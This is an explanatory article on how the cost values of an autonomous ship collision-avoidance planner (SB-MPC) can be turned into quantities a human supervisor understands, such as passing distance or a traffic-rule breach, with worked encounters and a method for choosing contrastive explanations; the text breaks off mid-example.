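# Semantic cost measures for explaining autonomous planners

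## Why a planner's cost values tell a supervisor little

On a ship with automated collision avoidance, software tracks nearby vessels, works out a change of course or speed that keeps clear of them, and proposes it to a human supervisor, who either accepts it or takes control. Suppose the software proposes a turn of about 30 degrees to starboard (to the right). It chose the turn by giving every manoeuvre on its list a penalty and taking the lowest, so the only record of why it chose to turn rather than hold course may be two numbers, such as 13 for turning and 50 for holding course. The supervisor cannot check those numbers against the radar, the chart or the traffic rules.

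A semantic cost measure is a quantity the supervisor already uses, such as the closest distance to the other ship in metres or the number of a traffic rule, which the display shows in place of the penalty. Jose, Madsen and colleagues introduced the name in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (April 2026). They were writing about ships, but the same difficulty arises with any software that chooses a plan by adding up penalties.

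### The supervisor's task

In the arrangement that Jose and colleagues describe, the supervisor gets an alert when an encounter with a risk of collision or grounding begins, and then one proposed path. The supervisor can only approve it or take the helm. Approving a bad manoeuvre can end in a collision, while taking over unnecessarily discards a good manoeuvre and uses up time.

The supervisor is there because the software is not yet good enough to work without one. Jose and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of perceiving traffic at sea, the way ships move, and the traffic rules, and they expect supervision to last for the foreseeable future. In their trial, for example, three of four officers rejected one proposal because they wanted to talk to the other ships first, which the planner could not do. The industry seems to have reached a similar view. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026),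 a vice president of the ship classification society ABS, describes a shift of attention from fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, does too. Under its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, crew and remote operators should be able to interpret the system's output, verify its decisions where appropriate, and override it. Every such ship should have a human master, who may be ashore if nobody is on board. Operators should get "ample time and sufficient information" to take over, and the software should be explainable in all its decision-making. The code sets goals, and designers choose the form of the explanation.

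IMO adopted the code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July as a voluntary instrument for cargo ships. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) schedules a committee session in December 2026 to re-establish the working group that will plan a trial period, adoption of a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, and entry into force on 1 January 2032.

Whoever is in control, the ship has to follow the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which date from 1972. Six of the rules matter most for a planner:

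- Rule 8: action to avoid a collision must be positive and in ample time, a change of course or speed must be large enough for the other vessel to notice, and the ships must pass at a safe distance.
- Rule 13: a vessel overtaking another keeps out of its way.
- Rule 14: when two power-driven vessels meet head-on, each turns to starboard, so that they pass port side to port side.
- Rule 15: when two power-driven vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side gives way and, if it can, avoids crossing ahead.
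- Rule 16: the vessel that must give way acts early and substantially, to keep well clear.
- Rule 17: the other vessel, the stand-on vessel, keeps its course and speed, but may act if the first fails to give way, and must act once the first can no longer prevent a collision alone.

Rules 13 to 17 apply to vessels in sight of one another. None of them gives a distance in metres or a time in seconds. Officers learn to judge what counts as "ample time" or "well clear", which depends on the ship, the water and the traffic. Hannaford and colleagues (2022) point to barriers to applying these rules to autonomous ships. An obvious one is that software needs a number for terms like these.

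### How the planner chooses

A planner is software that compares possible courses of action and selects one to carry out. A ship planner starts from a set of candidate manoeuvres and predicts where its own ship and the other vessels would go under each. It then puts every candidate through a cost function, a formula that gives the candidate a single number, and picks the lowest. The formula is a sum of cost terms. Each term stands for one objective, such as a low risk of collision, and a weight that the designers set fixes how much it counts against the others:

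total cost = (weight 1 × quantity 1) + (weight 2 × quantity 2) + …

Jose and colleagues write the total cost as φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ), where S is the traffic situation, τ is a candidate path and each f is one cost term, including any weight. Their planner, simulation-based model predictive control (SB-MPC), adds up seven cost terms with formulas more complex than a weight times a quantity.

People who ask for an explanation usually have a comparison in mind. "Why turn?" tends to mean "why turn instead of carrying on?" An answer to such a question is a contrastive explanation. It compares the plan the planner chose, called the fact, with an alternative plan, called the foil. On a ship, the natural foil is the nominal route, which the ship would follow if it made no avoidance manoeuvre. Other possible foils are a turn to port and a lower speed.

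The planner always picks the lowest total, so the fact never costs more than a foil from the same set of candidates. Saying that a proposal had the lowest cost therefore doesn't explain it, because the same is true of every proposal the planner makes. Any explanation based on costs has to come from the individual terms.

### A cost value on its own

In an invented encounter, another ship is crossing from starboard, so Rule 15 requires one's own ship to give way. The planner counts no collision risk beyond a set separation, called the safety distance. Its designers have set four weights: 0.04 for each metre by which the other ship passes inside the safety distance, 10 for each rule breach, 18 for each radian (about 57 degrees) of course change, and 2 for each metre per second of speed change.

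| Candidate | Metres inside safety distance | Rule breaches | Change | Total cost | Every cost × 10 | 1,000 added to every total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 1,000 (cost 40) | 1 (cost 10) | none | 50 | 500 | 1,050 |
| Turn to starboard | 100 (cost 4) | 0 | 0.5 radians (cost 9) | 13 | 130 | 1,013 |
| Slow down | 300 (cost 12) | 0 | 4 metres per second (cost 8) | 20 | 200 | 1,020 |

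The planner chooses the turn in all three of the right-hand columns. Multiplying all the costs by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every candidate's total, never changes the decision, because if φ(τ*) ≤ φ(τ′), then aφ(τ*) + b ≤ aφ(τ′) + b for any positive a and any b. The designers could do either without changing how the ship behaves, but the numbers on a display would look quite different. In the first of those columns, holding course costs nearly four times as much as turning, and in the last it costs less than 4 per cent more.

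The constant b could even differ between encounters, provided it was the same for every candidate within an encounter, so a total of 13 today and 40 yesterday is no evidence that yesterday's encounter was more dangerous. Percentages have the same problem. The collision term makes up 4 of the 13 points for the turn, or 31 per cent. If the designers had added the extra 1,000 points to that term for every candidate, the ship would still turn, but the term would make up 99 per cent of the total.

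The rescaling preserves the ratio between cost gaps. The gap between turning and holding course is 37 points, and the gap between turning and slowing down is 7. The first is a little over five times the second in all three columns. Comparing candidates therefore gives information that a single candidate's cost does not, which is one reason to explain plans by fact and foil.

The 37 points have no physical unit. The terms began as metres, radians, metres per second and a count of rule breaches, and a real planner may also include seconds, since a close pass one minute away is more pressing than one ten minutes away. Each weight removes the unit from its quantity so that the terms can be added, and a reader cannot recover the quantities from the total. The turn scores 13 for passing 100 metres inside the safety distance after a course change of half a radian, but a ship that held its course,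 broke no rule and passed 325 metres inside the safety distance would also score 13.

The weights also reflect judgements that a supervisor might dispute. In the example, one rule breach costs as much as 250 metres of lost separation, and a full radian of turning costs as much as 450 metres. These ratios affect what the ship does. If the designers raised only the weight on course changes, from 18 to 40, the turn would cost 24 and the planner would slow the ship down instead. A supervisor who sees only a total of 13 can't see the weights or how they affected the choice.

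A supervisor who worked with one planner for long enough might well learn that totals above 40 usually mean a bad encounter. People learn to read the Celsius scale in the same way, although its zero and unit are also arbitrary, because the scale stays the same and they have used it for years. I expect the supervisor's learning to be more fragile, because engineers retune weights and officers change ships. The total also combines several quantities, whereas a thermometer measures one, so experience with the scale would not tell the supervisor which quantity had changed.

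The remedy is to keep using cost values to choose the plan, but to show the supervisor an observable quantity for a cost term that favoured the chosen plan over the alternative. Instead of "collision cost 4 against 40", the supervisor reads that the ship will pass 900 metres farther from the other ship by turning than by holding course.

### The evidence that supervisors need something else

The arithmetic shows that a cost value has no fixed meaning, but how a trained officer would interpret one is a separate, empirical question. Jose and colleagues write that the values "may not present sufficient meaning to a human supervisor", citing Veitch and Alsos (2021), *Human-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Marine Autonomous Surface Vehicles*.

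That paper argues that developers, operators and passengers need different explanations of the same vessel. When software classifies an object on the water, a developer needs the probability that the classification is right. A ship's operator needs the other vessel's name, speed, heading and destination, and a passenger may only need to know that the ferry has detected it. In another example, which is closer to cost values, researchers working on automated docking had plotted a ship's changing thruster forces and angles in a form that only specialists could read. They then redrew the same information for navigators as a picture of the ship, with the power and direction of each thruster and a line for the distance to the nearest object. Veitch and Alsos argue that operators have to decide quickly whether to intervene and have no time to analyse complex plots.

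This is decent support for the general idea that an operator's display should not simply copy a developer's, but weak support for the claim that a planner's cost values tell a supervisor little. Veitch and Alsos never discuss cost values, and they report no experiment in which operators compared displays. Their concept paper uses examples from their own university in Norway, and they list their closeness to those examples as a limitation. Parts of the paper could even count against adding explanations. They compare an autonomous vessel to a dishwasher, which people use well without a window in the door, and they cite experiments suggesting that a more transparent model can leave its users less able to notice mistakes.

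So the case against raw cost values rests mostly on the arithmetic and common sense. The trial by Jose and colleagues had no group that saw raw costs. A direct test would be easy to design. It would show some officers the costs and others the distances, then compare their decisions. Officers would probably prefer the distances, but it is much harder to predict how much their decisions would improve.

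### Transparency and explainability

Mica Endsley, who studies how operators keep track of complex systems, distinguishes two kinds of help that a display can give. As Jose and colleagues report it, transparency means sharing what the system perceives and is doing, while explainability means making clear the objectives and decision-making behind its actions. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) similarly defines explainability as support for understanding the "logic, process, factors, or reasoning" behind what a system does or recommends.

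On a ship's display, transparency means showing the vessels the system has detected, their predicted tracks, and the course and speed it proposes. This lets a supervisor catch an important kind of error, such as a fishing boat that is plainly visible from the bridge but missing from the screen. No explanation can justify a proposal based on that false picture. In a simple encounter, the proposed path may also make the reason for it obvious. But if the display shows every vessel in the right place and the proposed turn still looks odd, more detail about the traffic will not help, because the supervisor needs to know how the planner ranked its options.

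Jose and colleagues attach contrastive explanations to the stage at which the planner selects one path from the alternatives. They take this stage from a scheme by van de Merwe and colleagues that divides collision avoidance into stages of information processing. They generate the explanations after the planner has found its solution but before the ship acts on it. Explanations of automated systems often cover only actions already taken, which is of little use to a person who has to approve a manoeuvre.

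The same quantity can describe the traffic or help explain the planner's choice. The closest point of approach, or CPA, is the moment when two moving ships are nearest, and the CPA distance is the distance between them at that moment. Radar displays have long shown the CPA distance for each vessel as information about the traffic. It becomes part of an explanation when a sentence compares it with the foil's CPA distance and gives the difference as the planner's reason for turning. That sentence is a claim about the cost function, and its accuracy depends on how closely the CPA distance is related to the collision term.

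## How a ship planner computes its costs

The planner's formulas determine how closely the CPA distance is related to the collision term. Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro published SB-MPC in 2016 in *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*. Jose and colleagues chose it for their explanations because it is prominent in maritime work and each part of its cost function can be read off separately.

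SB-MPC is a form of model predictive control, a family of methods that predict where a system will go under different commands, apply the first few seconds of the best plan, and then plan again with new measurements. Most of these methods search for the best plan by numerical optimisation. In crowded water, that search can settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall, and its running time is hard to predict. Johansen and colleagues instead have SB-MPC simulate every manoeuvre on a short fixed list and compare the results. It always finds the manoeuvre on the list with the lowest cost after a known number of calculations, but it can't find a better one that isn't on the list.

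### The candidates

Each candidate combines a course offset with a propulsion setting. The course offset is either 0 or 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 or 90 degrees to either side. The propulsion setting, P, is 1 for normal speed, 0.5 for slow ahead, 0 for stop and −1 for full reverse. The 13 offsets and 4 settings give 52 candidates. One of them, with no offset and normal speed, is the nominal route, and the other 51 are avoidance manoeuvres.

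The offset works on top of the ship's ordinary guidance, which steers towards a point some way ahead on the planned route:

commanded course = guidance course + course offset

An offset of zero therefore takes the ship back to its route, and the planner doesn't need a separate plan for returning.

For each candidate, the planner simulates its own ship's path. The full version uses a model of how the hull responds to rudder, propeller, wind and current. The planner usually assumes that other ships will continue in a straight line at their present speed. Hagen (2017) also tried straight lines for the planner's own ship because the test boat's computer was too slow for the full model (*Collision Avoidance for ASVs Using Model Predictive Control*, a master's thesis supervised by Johansen). This simplification is tolerable for a small boat that turns quickly. Hagen's straight-line version simulates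 300 seconds in half-second steps for each candidate, so one run compares positions about 31,000 times for every other ship.

Johansen and colleagues normally keep the offset and the propulsion setting fixed for the whole prediction. Allowing one switch along the way would increase the number of candidates from 52 to 52 × 52 = 2,704. In *Scenario-Based Model Predictive Control with Different Numbers of Decision Steps* (2022), Hagen and co-workers investigated whether such extra steps improve the ship's behaviour. Jose and colleagues use candidates in which the ship turns away and later returns to its original path. They adopted this return from the same line of work.

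### Collision risk

At every time step the planner calculates a risk factor R for each of the other ships:

R = (1 / t^p) × (safety distance / d)^q, if d is no more than the safety distance

R = 0, if d is greater

Here t is the number of seconds from now and d is the predicted distance between the ships at that moment. The exponents p and q set how strongly time and distance count. Johansen and colleagues suggest p = 1 and q = 4 as typical values, so halving the time to a danger doubles its weight and halving the distance multiplies it by sixteen. The time factor gives priority to imminent dangers because they can be predicted more accurately and leave less time to act.

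R can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. For example, a pass at half the safety distance ten seconds from now gives R = 16/10 = 1.6. R also drops abruptly at the edge of the safety distance, from 1/t^p at exactly that distance to zero just beyond it.

The planner then multiplies R by a cost C for the collision itself:

C = K_coll × (relative speed)²

Relative speed is one ship's speed as seen from the other. Johansen and colleagues square it because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. If two ships meet head-on, each travelling at 5 metres per second, their relative speed is 10 metres per second and the factor is 100. If one ship overtakes another with a difference of 1 metre per second, the factor is only 1. When the planner cannot avoid every ship, this term steers it towards the least violent collision. The weight K_coll can depend on the other ship's type and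 size and on which ship has to give way, though in Hagen's version it depends only on size.

The designers choose the safety distance. It must be large enough to keep the ship well clear, as Rule 16 requires, and to allow for errors in the predicted tracks. Johansen and colleagues recommend more room for vessels that are fishing, sailing or unable to manoeuvre freely.

Tengesdal, Brekke and Johansen (2020), in *On Collision Risk Assessment for Autonomous Ships Using Scenario-Based MPC*, call this risk formula "ad hoc" and replace it with an estimated probability that the other ship will enter the safety zone. In their simulated head-on meeting, the original planner passed slightly inside the safety distance because the tracking software misjudged the other ship's direction for the first 37 seconds. The new version kept a larger margin. They deliberately made the tracking software very uncertain,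 so the test shows more about how the planners perform with bad data than in ordinary conditions. Still, the distance d in the original formula is a prediction, and the formula does not separately account for its uncertainty.

### Breaches of the traffic rules

The planner adds a fixed penalty, κ, when a candidate appears to breach Rule 14 (head-on meetings) or Rule 15 (crossings). It decides this with a few geometric tests at each time step:

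- Close: the other ship is within a set rule distance, beyond which the planner treats the COLREGs as not yet applying.
- Starboard: the other ship lies to the right of the own ship's heading.
- Head-on: the other ship is close and moving, its direction of travel is within 22.5 degrees of exactly opposite, and it lies within a chosen angle of straight ahead. Hagen sets that angle to 15 degrees.
- Crossing: the other ship is close and the two directions of travel differ by more than 68.5 degrees. Hagen also requires that the other ship is heading towards the own ship.
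- Overtaken: the other ship is close and faster, and the two directions differ by less than 68.5 degrees.

When the other ship is close and to starboard, the planner counts a breach of Rule 14 if that ship is head-on, or of Rule 15 if it is crossing and not overtaking. The indicator μ is 1 if the planner counts either breach and 0 otherwise, and the penalty is κ × μ.

The tests check whether another ship is on the wrong side. In a head-on meeting, a ship close to starboard means the candidate has gone the wrong way. In a crossing, the give-way vessel normally turns far enough to starboard to put the other ship on its port side and pass behind it.

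Other rules affect other parts of the cost function. The requirement to act early affects how far ahead the planner looks, and the requirement to keep well clear affects the safety distance and q. Changes of course and speed are penalized partly because a stand-on vessel must keep both constant. A planner can therefore follow a rule because of a cost term that does not explicitly represent that rule.

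### Leaving the route and changing the command

Two penalties keep the ship near its nominal route and speed:

K_P × (1 − P) + K_χ × χ²

χ (the Greek letter chi) is the course offset in radians. Because the formula squares it, a 90-degree offset costs 36 times as much as a 15-degree offset. The speed penalty grows in proportion to the reduction: full reverse costs twice as much as stopping.

Two further penalties discourage the planner from changing its previous command unless the change brings a real gain:

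K_ΔP × |P − previous P| + K_Δχ × (χ − previous χ)²

Johansen and colleagues left the exact form of these two terms open, and the version here is Hagen's. The weight K_Δχ is higher for turns to port than to starboard, so the planner tends to choose starboard, the side the rules usually favour. Tengesdal and colleagues also make K_χ higher for port.

A later version of the planner adds transitional costs, which apply to avoidance manoeuvres that the ship is already carrying out. The planner has to predict what the ship's guidance system will do. Hagen's thesis had pointed out that the guidance software in an existing vessel may be hard to obtain, and that a wrong prediction can make the ship behave badly. With transitional costs, the planner can follow the COLREGs without an accurate model of the guidance system, so the same planner can be used on different vessels. Hagen, Kufoalor and colleagues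 presented this version in *MPC-based Collision Avoidance Strategy for Existing Marine Vessel Guidance Systems* (2018) and tested it in full-scale experiments at sea.

### The total

Johansen and colleagues combine the terms as follows:

total cost = the largest value of (C × R + κ × μ), over all other ships and all time steps

+ K_P × (1 − P) + K_χ × χ²

+ K_ΔP × |P − previous P| + K_Δχ × (χ − previous χ)²

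+ a grounding penalty, taken from the chart

The planner computes this total for all 52 candidates and sends the autopilot the offset and propulsion setting with the lowest total. It treats every danger as a penalty rather than an absolute prohibition, so there is a candidate with the lowest total even when every candidate is bad.

Jose and colleagues add up seven terms: collision risk, rule compliance, transitional cost, deviation from the reference speed and course, and change from the previous speed and course. They leave out the grounding penalty because their scenarios contain no shallow water. But the 2016 formula puts the collision and rule costs inside a maximum, so the result can differ from a sum of separate terms. Suppose a candidate passes one ship dangerously, at a collision cost of 5, and breaches a rule towards a second ship that it passes at a safe distance, at a penalty of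 3. The formula counts only the larger value, 5, whereas adding the two terms separately would give 8. In this case the rule breach does not affect the planner's choice, because avoiding it while keeping the same dangerous pass would not lower the maximum.

The problem mostly disappears with one other ship, since the breach and the greatest risk tend to occur together, but it matters more in traffic with several vessels. An explanation that compares one cost term at a time needs the terms to be additive.

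### A set of weights

These are the values that Hagen used with straight-line prediction:

| Setting | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Time exponent | p | 1 |
| Distance exponent | q | 4 |
| Safety distance | | 40 m |
| Rule distance | | 200 m |
| Collision weight | K_coll | 0.5 |
| Rule penalty | κ | 3.0 |
| Speed weight | K_P | 4.0 |
| Speed-change weight | K_ΔP | 3.5 |
| Course weight | K_χ | 1.3 |
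| Course-change weight, to starboard | K_Δχ | 0.9 |
| Course-change weight, to port | K_Δχ | 1.2 |

The distances suit a small boat, and a large cargo ship would need much more room. Hagen prepared to test on the *Telemetron*, which is 8 metres long and can reach 34 knots. Jose and colleagues later simulated the same vessel.

Some weights are set partly to correct errors in the prediction, not only to reflect safety or good seamanship. Hagen used a speed weight of 2.5 and a speed-change weight of 2.0 with the more detailed ship model, but raised both for the straight-line model. The straight-line model treats a reduction in speed as instantaneous, which made slowing down look better than it was, so the planner slowed down too often. A supervisor who saw the high cost for slowing down could easily mistake it for a judgement about efficiency, when part of it corrects the prediction error.

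Tengesdal and colleagues started partly from Hagen's values and adjusted them by trial and error. They kept the safety distance of 40 metres but set the rule penalty to 10 and the speed weight to 9. Johansen and colleagues warn that tuning takes time because the parameters are interdependent. They add that it involves economic, ethical and legal considerations that the COLREGs don't settle.

### A worked encounter

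This example is invented, but it uses Hagen's weights and resembles a head-on test in the thesis, where the ships also start 600 metres apart. The planner's ship is heading north at 5 metres per second. Another ship is 600 metres ahead and 20 metres to port, heading south at the same speed. The calculation treats both ships as points that move in straight lines, and it assumes that turns and speed changes take effect instantly. It omits the transitional cost because no avoidance manoeuvre is under way.

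If the ship holds its course, the gap closes at 10 metres per second. The CPA is 60 seconds away, with a distance of 20 metres. The costs are:

C = 0.5 × 10² = 50

R = (1/60) × (40/20)⁴ = 16/60 ≈ 0.267

C × R ≈ 13.3

The other ship stays on the port side, so there is no rule penalty, and the ship has not changed its course or speed. The total cost is 13.3.

If the ship turns 15 degrees to starboard, the CPA distance rises to about 98 metres. That is outside the safety distance, so the collision cost is zero. The other ship is still to port whenever it is close, so there is no rule penalty. Fifteen degrees is 0.262 radians, and its square is 0.0685. Leaving the course adds a cost of 1.3 × 0.0685 ≈ 0.089, and changing the command adds 0.9 × 0.0685 ≈ 0.062, for a total of about 0.15.

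If the ship turns 15 degrees to port, it crosses ahead of the other ship and the CPA distance is about 58 metres. The collision cost is again zero, but the other ship is now to starboard when it comes within 200 metres, so the rule penalty of 3 applies. The course penalties add 0.17, for a total of 3.17.

| Candidate | CPA distance | Collision cost | Rule penalty | Leaving course or speed | Changing the command | Total |
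|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 20 m | 13.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.33 |
| 15° to starboard | 98 m | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 15° to port | 58 m | 0 | 3.00 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 3.17 |
| 45° to port | 211 m | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1.54 |
| Hold course, slow ahead | 20 m | 5.63 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 9.38 |

The planner chooses a turn of 15 degrees to starboard, which has the lowest cost of all 52 candidates. Larger turns to starboard also avoid the other ship but have higher costs, and any reduction in speed adds at least 3.75 by itself. The formula has no term that favors turns that are easy to see, although Rule 8 requires them to be. Only the list of candidates, where the smallest turn is 15 degrees, prevents the planner from choosing a smaller one.

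Slowing down leaves the CPA distance at 20 metres but cuts the collision cost by more than half. The relative speed falls from 10 to 7.5 metres per second, and the CPA comes after 80 seconds instead of 60.

The 15-degree port turn fails the crossing test rather than the head-on test, although a seafarer would call this a head-on meeting. By the time the ships are within 200 metres of each other, the other ship is about 25 degrees off the bow, outside the head-on test's 15-degree limit. The total cost is the same either way because both tests trigger the same penalty.

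That penalty is easier to judge as a distance. For two ships approaching at 10 metres per second with a minute to go, passing at about 29 metres has a collision cost of 3, so Hagen's weights make a rule breach about as bad as passing that close. With a penalty of 10, as in Tengesdal and colleagues' version, the equivalent distance is about 21 metres.

The 45-degree port turn has less than half the cost of the 15-degree one. It keeps the ships 211 metres apart, and the planner counts a breach of Rule 14 only within 200 metres, a limit that the rule itself does not contain. Raising the rule penalty would not help, because the planner does not apply it to this turn.

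Starboard turns still have a much lower cost than port turns here, but Hagen found a case where the planner chose port. Another ship was crossing from starboard, so the simulated boat had to give way. A turn large enough to pass well behind the other ship had a high cost, while a small turn to port kept that ship just outside the distance at which the rule penalty applies. The boat turned to port first, then reversed to starboard once no port turn could keep the other ship outside that distance. Hagen calls this an obvious problem because the COLREGs require clear action, and suggests more careful tuning or a rule penalty that depends on distance.

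### Five seconds later

The planner repeats the calculation about every five seconds. In the worked encounter, the ship has moved about 6 metres to starboard of its route by the next calculation. If it returned to its original course now, it would pass the other ship at about 26 metres, and the total cost would be about 4.8. The cost of continuing on the new course has fallen from 0.15 to 0.09 because the command no longer changes, even though the traffic has done nothing unexpected.

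As the ship moves away from its route, the guidance system steers back towards it more and more strongly, so a fixed offset no longer gives a fixed course. In Hagen's head-on simulations, the planner responded by increasing the offset in steps, and the boat's course stayed roughly constant. A supervisor who watched only the offset might have thought that the boat was turning further and further away.

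The same effect caused a more serious problem when the boat overtook a slower vessel. The boat began to pass on the starboard side, and the offset it needed kept growing. In the simulation with the detailed ship model, once the offset reached 30 degrees, cancelling the manoeuvre and passing on the port side had a lower cost than continuing.

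## How the term to be explained is chosen

The manoeuvre with the lowest total cost may have a higher cost than the alternative on some terms, and a line on a display has room for one or two terms at most. Jose and colleagues therefore need one rule for choosing the foil and another for choosing the term. Both rules draw on older work about what people want when they ask why something happened.

### Explanation by comparison

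The philosopher Peter Lipton began his 1990 essay *Contrastive Explanation* from the view that to explain an event is to give its cause. But events have many causes, and only some of them answer a given question. His later essay *Making a Difference* uses the example of a famine in India. A drought explains why the famine came this year and not in other years. The government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India and not other countries. Lipton proposes looking for a cause in one case that has no counterpart in the other. For example, an invitation from Monash University explains why a philosopher went there rather than to Oxford only if Oxford did not invite him too.

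Lipton admits that this works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. If a field deflects a particle, the foil is the straight path the particle would otherwise have taken, and there is no second particle to examine. A ship's nominal route is the same kind of foil. SB-MPC avoids this problem by simulating both paths and computing the same terms for each. Fact and foil also usually differ in several ways, some of which work against each other. Lipton leaves open what an explanation should include in that case, and this problem is harder to avoid.

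Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) brought this literature to AI researchers, most of whom he thought were unaware of it. It reports that people ask for explanations relative to a foil, often an unspoken one, and rarely expect a complete list of causes. *Explainable AI* (2017), crediting Lipton, adds that a person can answer a contrastive question without knowing every cause, because only the difference matters. This is less of an advantage for SB-MPC, where the computer already has every term. The main benefit for a supervisor is a short answer.

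### Choosing the foil

Jose and colleagues compare each proposal with two foils. One is the nominal route, which answers "why do anything?" The other, which they call the alternative, answers "why not do something else?" To find it, they pick a characteristic, such as a port turn, discard every candidate without it, and take the cheapest of the rest:

τ_alt = the candidate with the lowest φ(S, τ), among those with the chosen characteristic

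Other systems often let the user pick the characteristic, but Jose and colleagues picked it themselves for each scenario, aiming for one that a seafarer would likely choose. They based their list of five characteristics partly on how navigators describe manoeuvres and on discussions with a certified officer.

Choosing the lowest-cost candidate is a sensible way to avoid comparing the proposal with a weak alternative. If the proposal beats the lowest-cost port turn, it beats every port turn on the list. But the supervisor may have a different port turn in mind, which the planner may have rejected for a different reason.

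### Choosing the term

Once there is a fact τ* and a foil τ′, the procedure keeps the cost terms on which the fact is cheaper. With F for the set of all terms:

F_exp = { f in F : f(S, τ*) < f(S, τ′) }

It then picks the term with the largest saving:

f_exp = the f in F_exp with the lowest value of f(S, τ*) − f(S, τ′)

Every difference in that set is negative, so the lowest value is the largest saving. The display shows the cost measure for only that term because Jose and colleagues want to avoid overloading the supervisor.

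Because the procedure compares differences, the arbitrary scale and constants of raw costs do not affect which term it picks.

The procedure also limits what the comparison with the nominal route can show. Jose and colleagues generate the explanations when the planner first adds an offset. At that moment the nominal route has no penalty for leaving the route or changing the command, so the fact cannot have a lower cost on those terms. Transitional costs do not apply because no avoidance manoeuvre is under way. The fact can therefore have a lower cost only on collision risk and rule compliance.

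### The worked encounter again

In the head-on encounter calculated earlier with Hagen's weights, the procedure selects terms that an officer might also give as reasons. The planner turns 15 degrees to starboard at a total cost of 0.15. Compared with the nominal route, this turn lowers the collision risk term by 13.33 and lowers no other term, so the procedure selects collision risk. Compared with a 15-degree turn to port, it lowers the rule penalty by 3.00 and the term for changing the command by about 0.02, so the procedure selects the rule penalty.

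The procedure would never choose the 15-degree port turn as its foil, because the lowest-cost port turn is the 45-degree one. That turn stays outside the distance at which the planner applies the rule penalty. The table shows all five characteristics applied to the same encounter. For a starboard turn, it leaves out the fact (the plan being explained), since a plan cannot be its own foil.

| Characteristic | Condition | Cheapest candidate | Total | Term selected | Saving |
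|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port turn | Offset to port | 45° to port | 1.54 | Leaving the course | 0.71 |
| Starboard turn | Offset to starboard | 30° to starboard | 0.60 | Leaving the course | 0.27 |
| Reduced speed | Slower than the fact | 15° to starboard, slow ahead | 3.90 | Leaving the speed | 2.00 |
| Closer to original route | Smaller course offset than the fact | No turn, stop | 9.17 | Leaving the speed | 4.00 |
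| Farther from original route | Larger course offset than the fact | 30° to starboard | 0.60 | Leaving the course | 0.27 |

None of the five alternatives leads to an explanation about collision risk or the traffic rules. A supervisor who asked "why not turn to port?" would learn that a port turn takes the ship farther off course, even though the obvious answer is Rule 14. The rule penalty affected the result only because it was so high for the smaller port turns that a larger one became the foil.

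The row for reduced speed has a different problem. An officer who asks why the ship doesn't slow down probably means "instead of turning", but the condition mentions only speed, so the lowest-cost candidate makes the same turn as the proposal and also slows down. The resulting explanation is that the proposal keeps its speed, which the officer already knew. The procedure would have selected collision risk, with a saving of 5.63, if it had compared the proposal with slowing down on the original course.

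I expect this pattern to be fairly common with one other ship and plenty of room. The lowest-cost alternative usually avoids a collision too, so only the smaller penalties separate it from the fact. The pattern isn't universal, though. Jose and colleagues illustrate their concept with an alternative that differs from the proposal in its CPA distance, and different weights or heavier traffic could produce such a difference.

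Three of the four officers in their trial wanted to choose the foil themselves, and one suggested that the system offer a first option that the supervisor could change. Participants asked for foils with different CPA distances and different times to CPA. One saw no need for reduced-speed foils because ships rarely slow down to avoid each other. Letting the supervisor specify both the course and the speed of the foil would fix the problem in the reduced-speed row, but it would take time that a supervisor may not have.

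### What the proposal gives up

The set F_exp contains only the terms that favour the fact, so it leaves out those that do not favour it. In an invented example with Hagen's weights, another ship is crossing from starboard, shoals on both sides give every turn too high a cost, and the planner proposes to stop.

| Term | Hold course and speed | Stop | Saving from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
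| Rule penalty | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Leaving the speed | 0 | 4.0 | −4.0 |
| Changing the speed command | 0 | 3.5 | −3.5 |
| Total | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

The procedure selects collision risk, and the supervisor reads that stopping will make the ship pass farther from the other vessel. That is true, but the planner rated stopping only slightly better than holding course. Raising the speed weight from 4.0 to 4.6 would have made it hold course. The supervisor would see the same kind of sentence if stopping had been better by 50 points.

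A supervisor's own judgement can add the most when the options' scores are close. The officer may know that the other ship is about to turn, or that stopping here would block a ferry. Such knowledge should easily outweigh a half-point difference, but the display doesn't show that the margin is so small.

Lipton's idea does not require this one-sidedness. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) translates the idea into description logics, which are formal languages for representing knowledge. The paper first defines a contrastive explanation as everything that belongs to the reasons for the fact or to those for the foil, but not to both, which keeps the differences in both directions. It then argues that differences alone may not be enough and adds a requirement about how similar the two sets of reasons are.

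### The weights decide the reason

Changing one weight can change the explanation without changing what the ship does. Suppose the planner rejects a foil that breaches a rule and passes another ship at 25 metres, 60 seconds from now, at a relative speed of 10 metres per second. The collision cost is about 5.5. If the proposed manoeuvre has neither problem, collision risk is the larger saving under Hagen's rule penalty of 3, so it would be the explanation displayed. With the penalty of 10 that Tengesdal and colleagues used, all else equal, the explanation would be the rule breach.

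Both explanations are true, since the foil has both faults. But a supervisor might think the choice between them reflects the encounter, when it comes from a number that engineers set by trial and error.

The term chosen also depends on how the designers divide the cost function. In the worked encounter, the 45-degree port turn costs 0.71 more than the fact for leaving the course and 0.68 more for changing the command. If the turn also had a rule penalty of 1, the rule term would be chosen because it is larger than either course term. If the designers had combined the two course terms into one worth 1.39, that term would be chosen instead, even though the ship would behave identically.

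### When the terms do not add up

The definition of F_exp assumes that the total is a sum of separate terms, but the formula by Johansen and colleagues contains a maximum, so its total is not such a sum. With several ships, the largest value for the fact and the largest value for the foil may come from different ships.

In another invented encounter, holding course takes the ship close to Ship A and breaches Rule 15 towards it. Turning to starboard leaves enough room to remove the risk of collision with Ship A but still breaches Rule 15. The turn also brings the ship close to Ship B, a slower vessel it is overtaking, but this breaches no rule that the planner checks. The table omits the small course penalties for turning.

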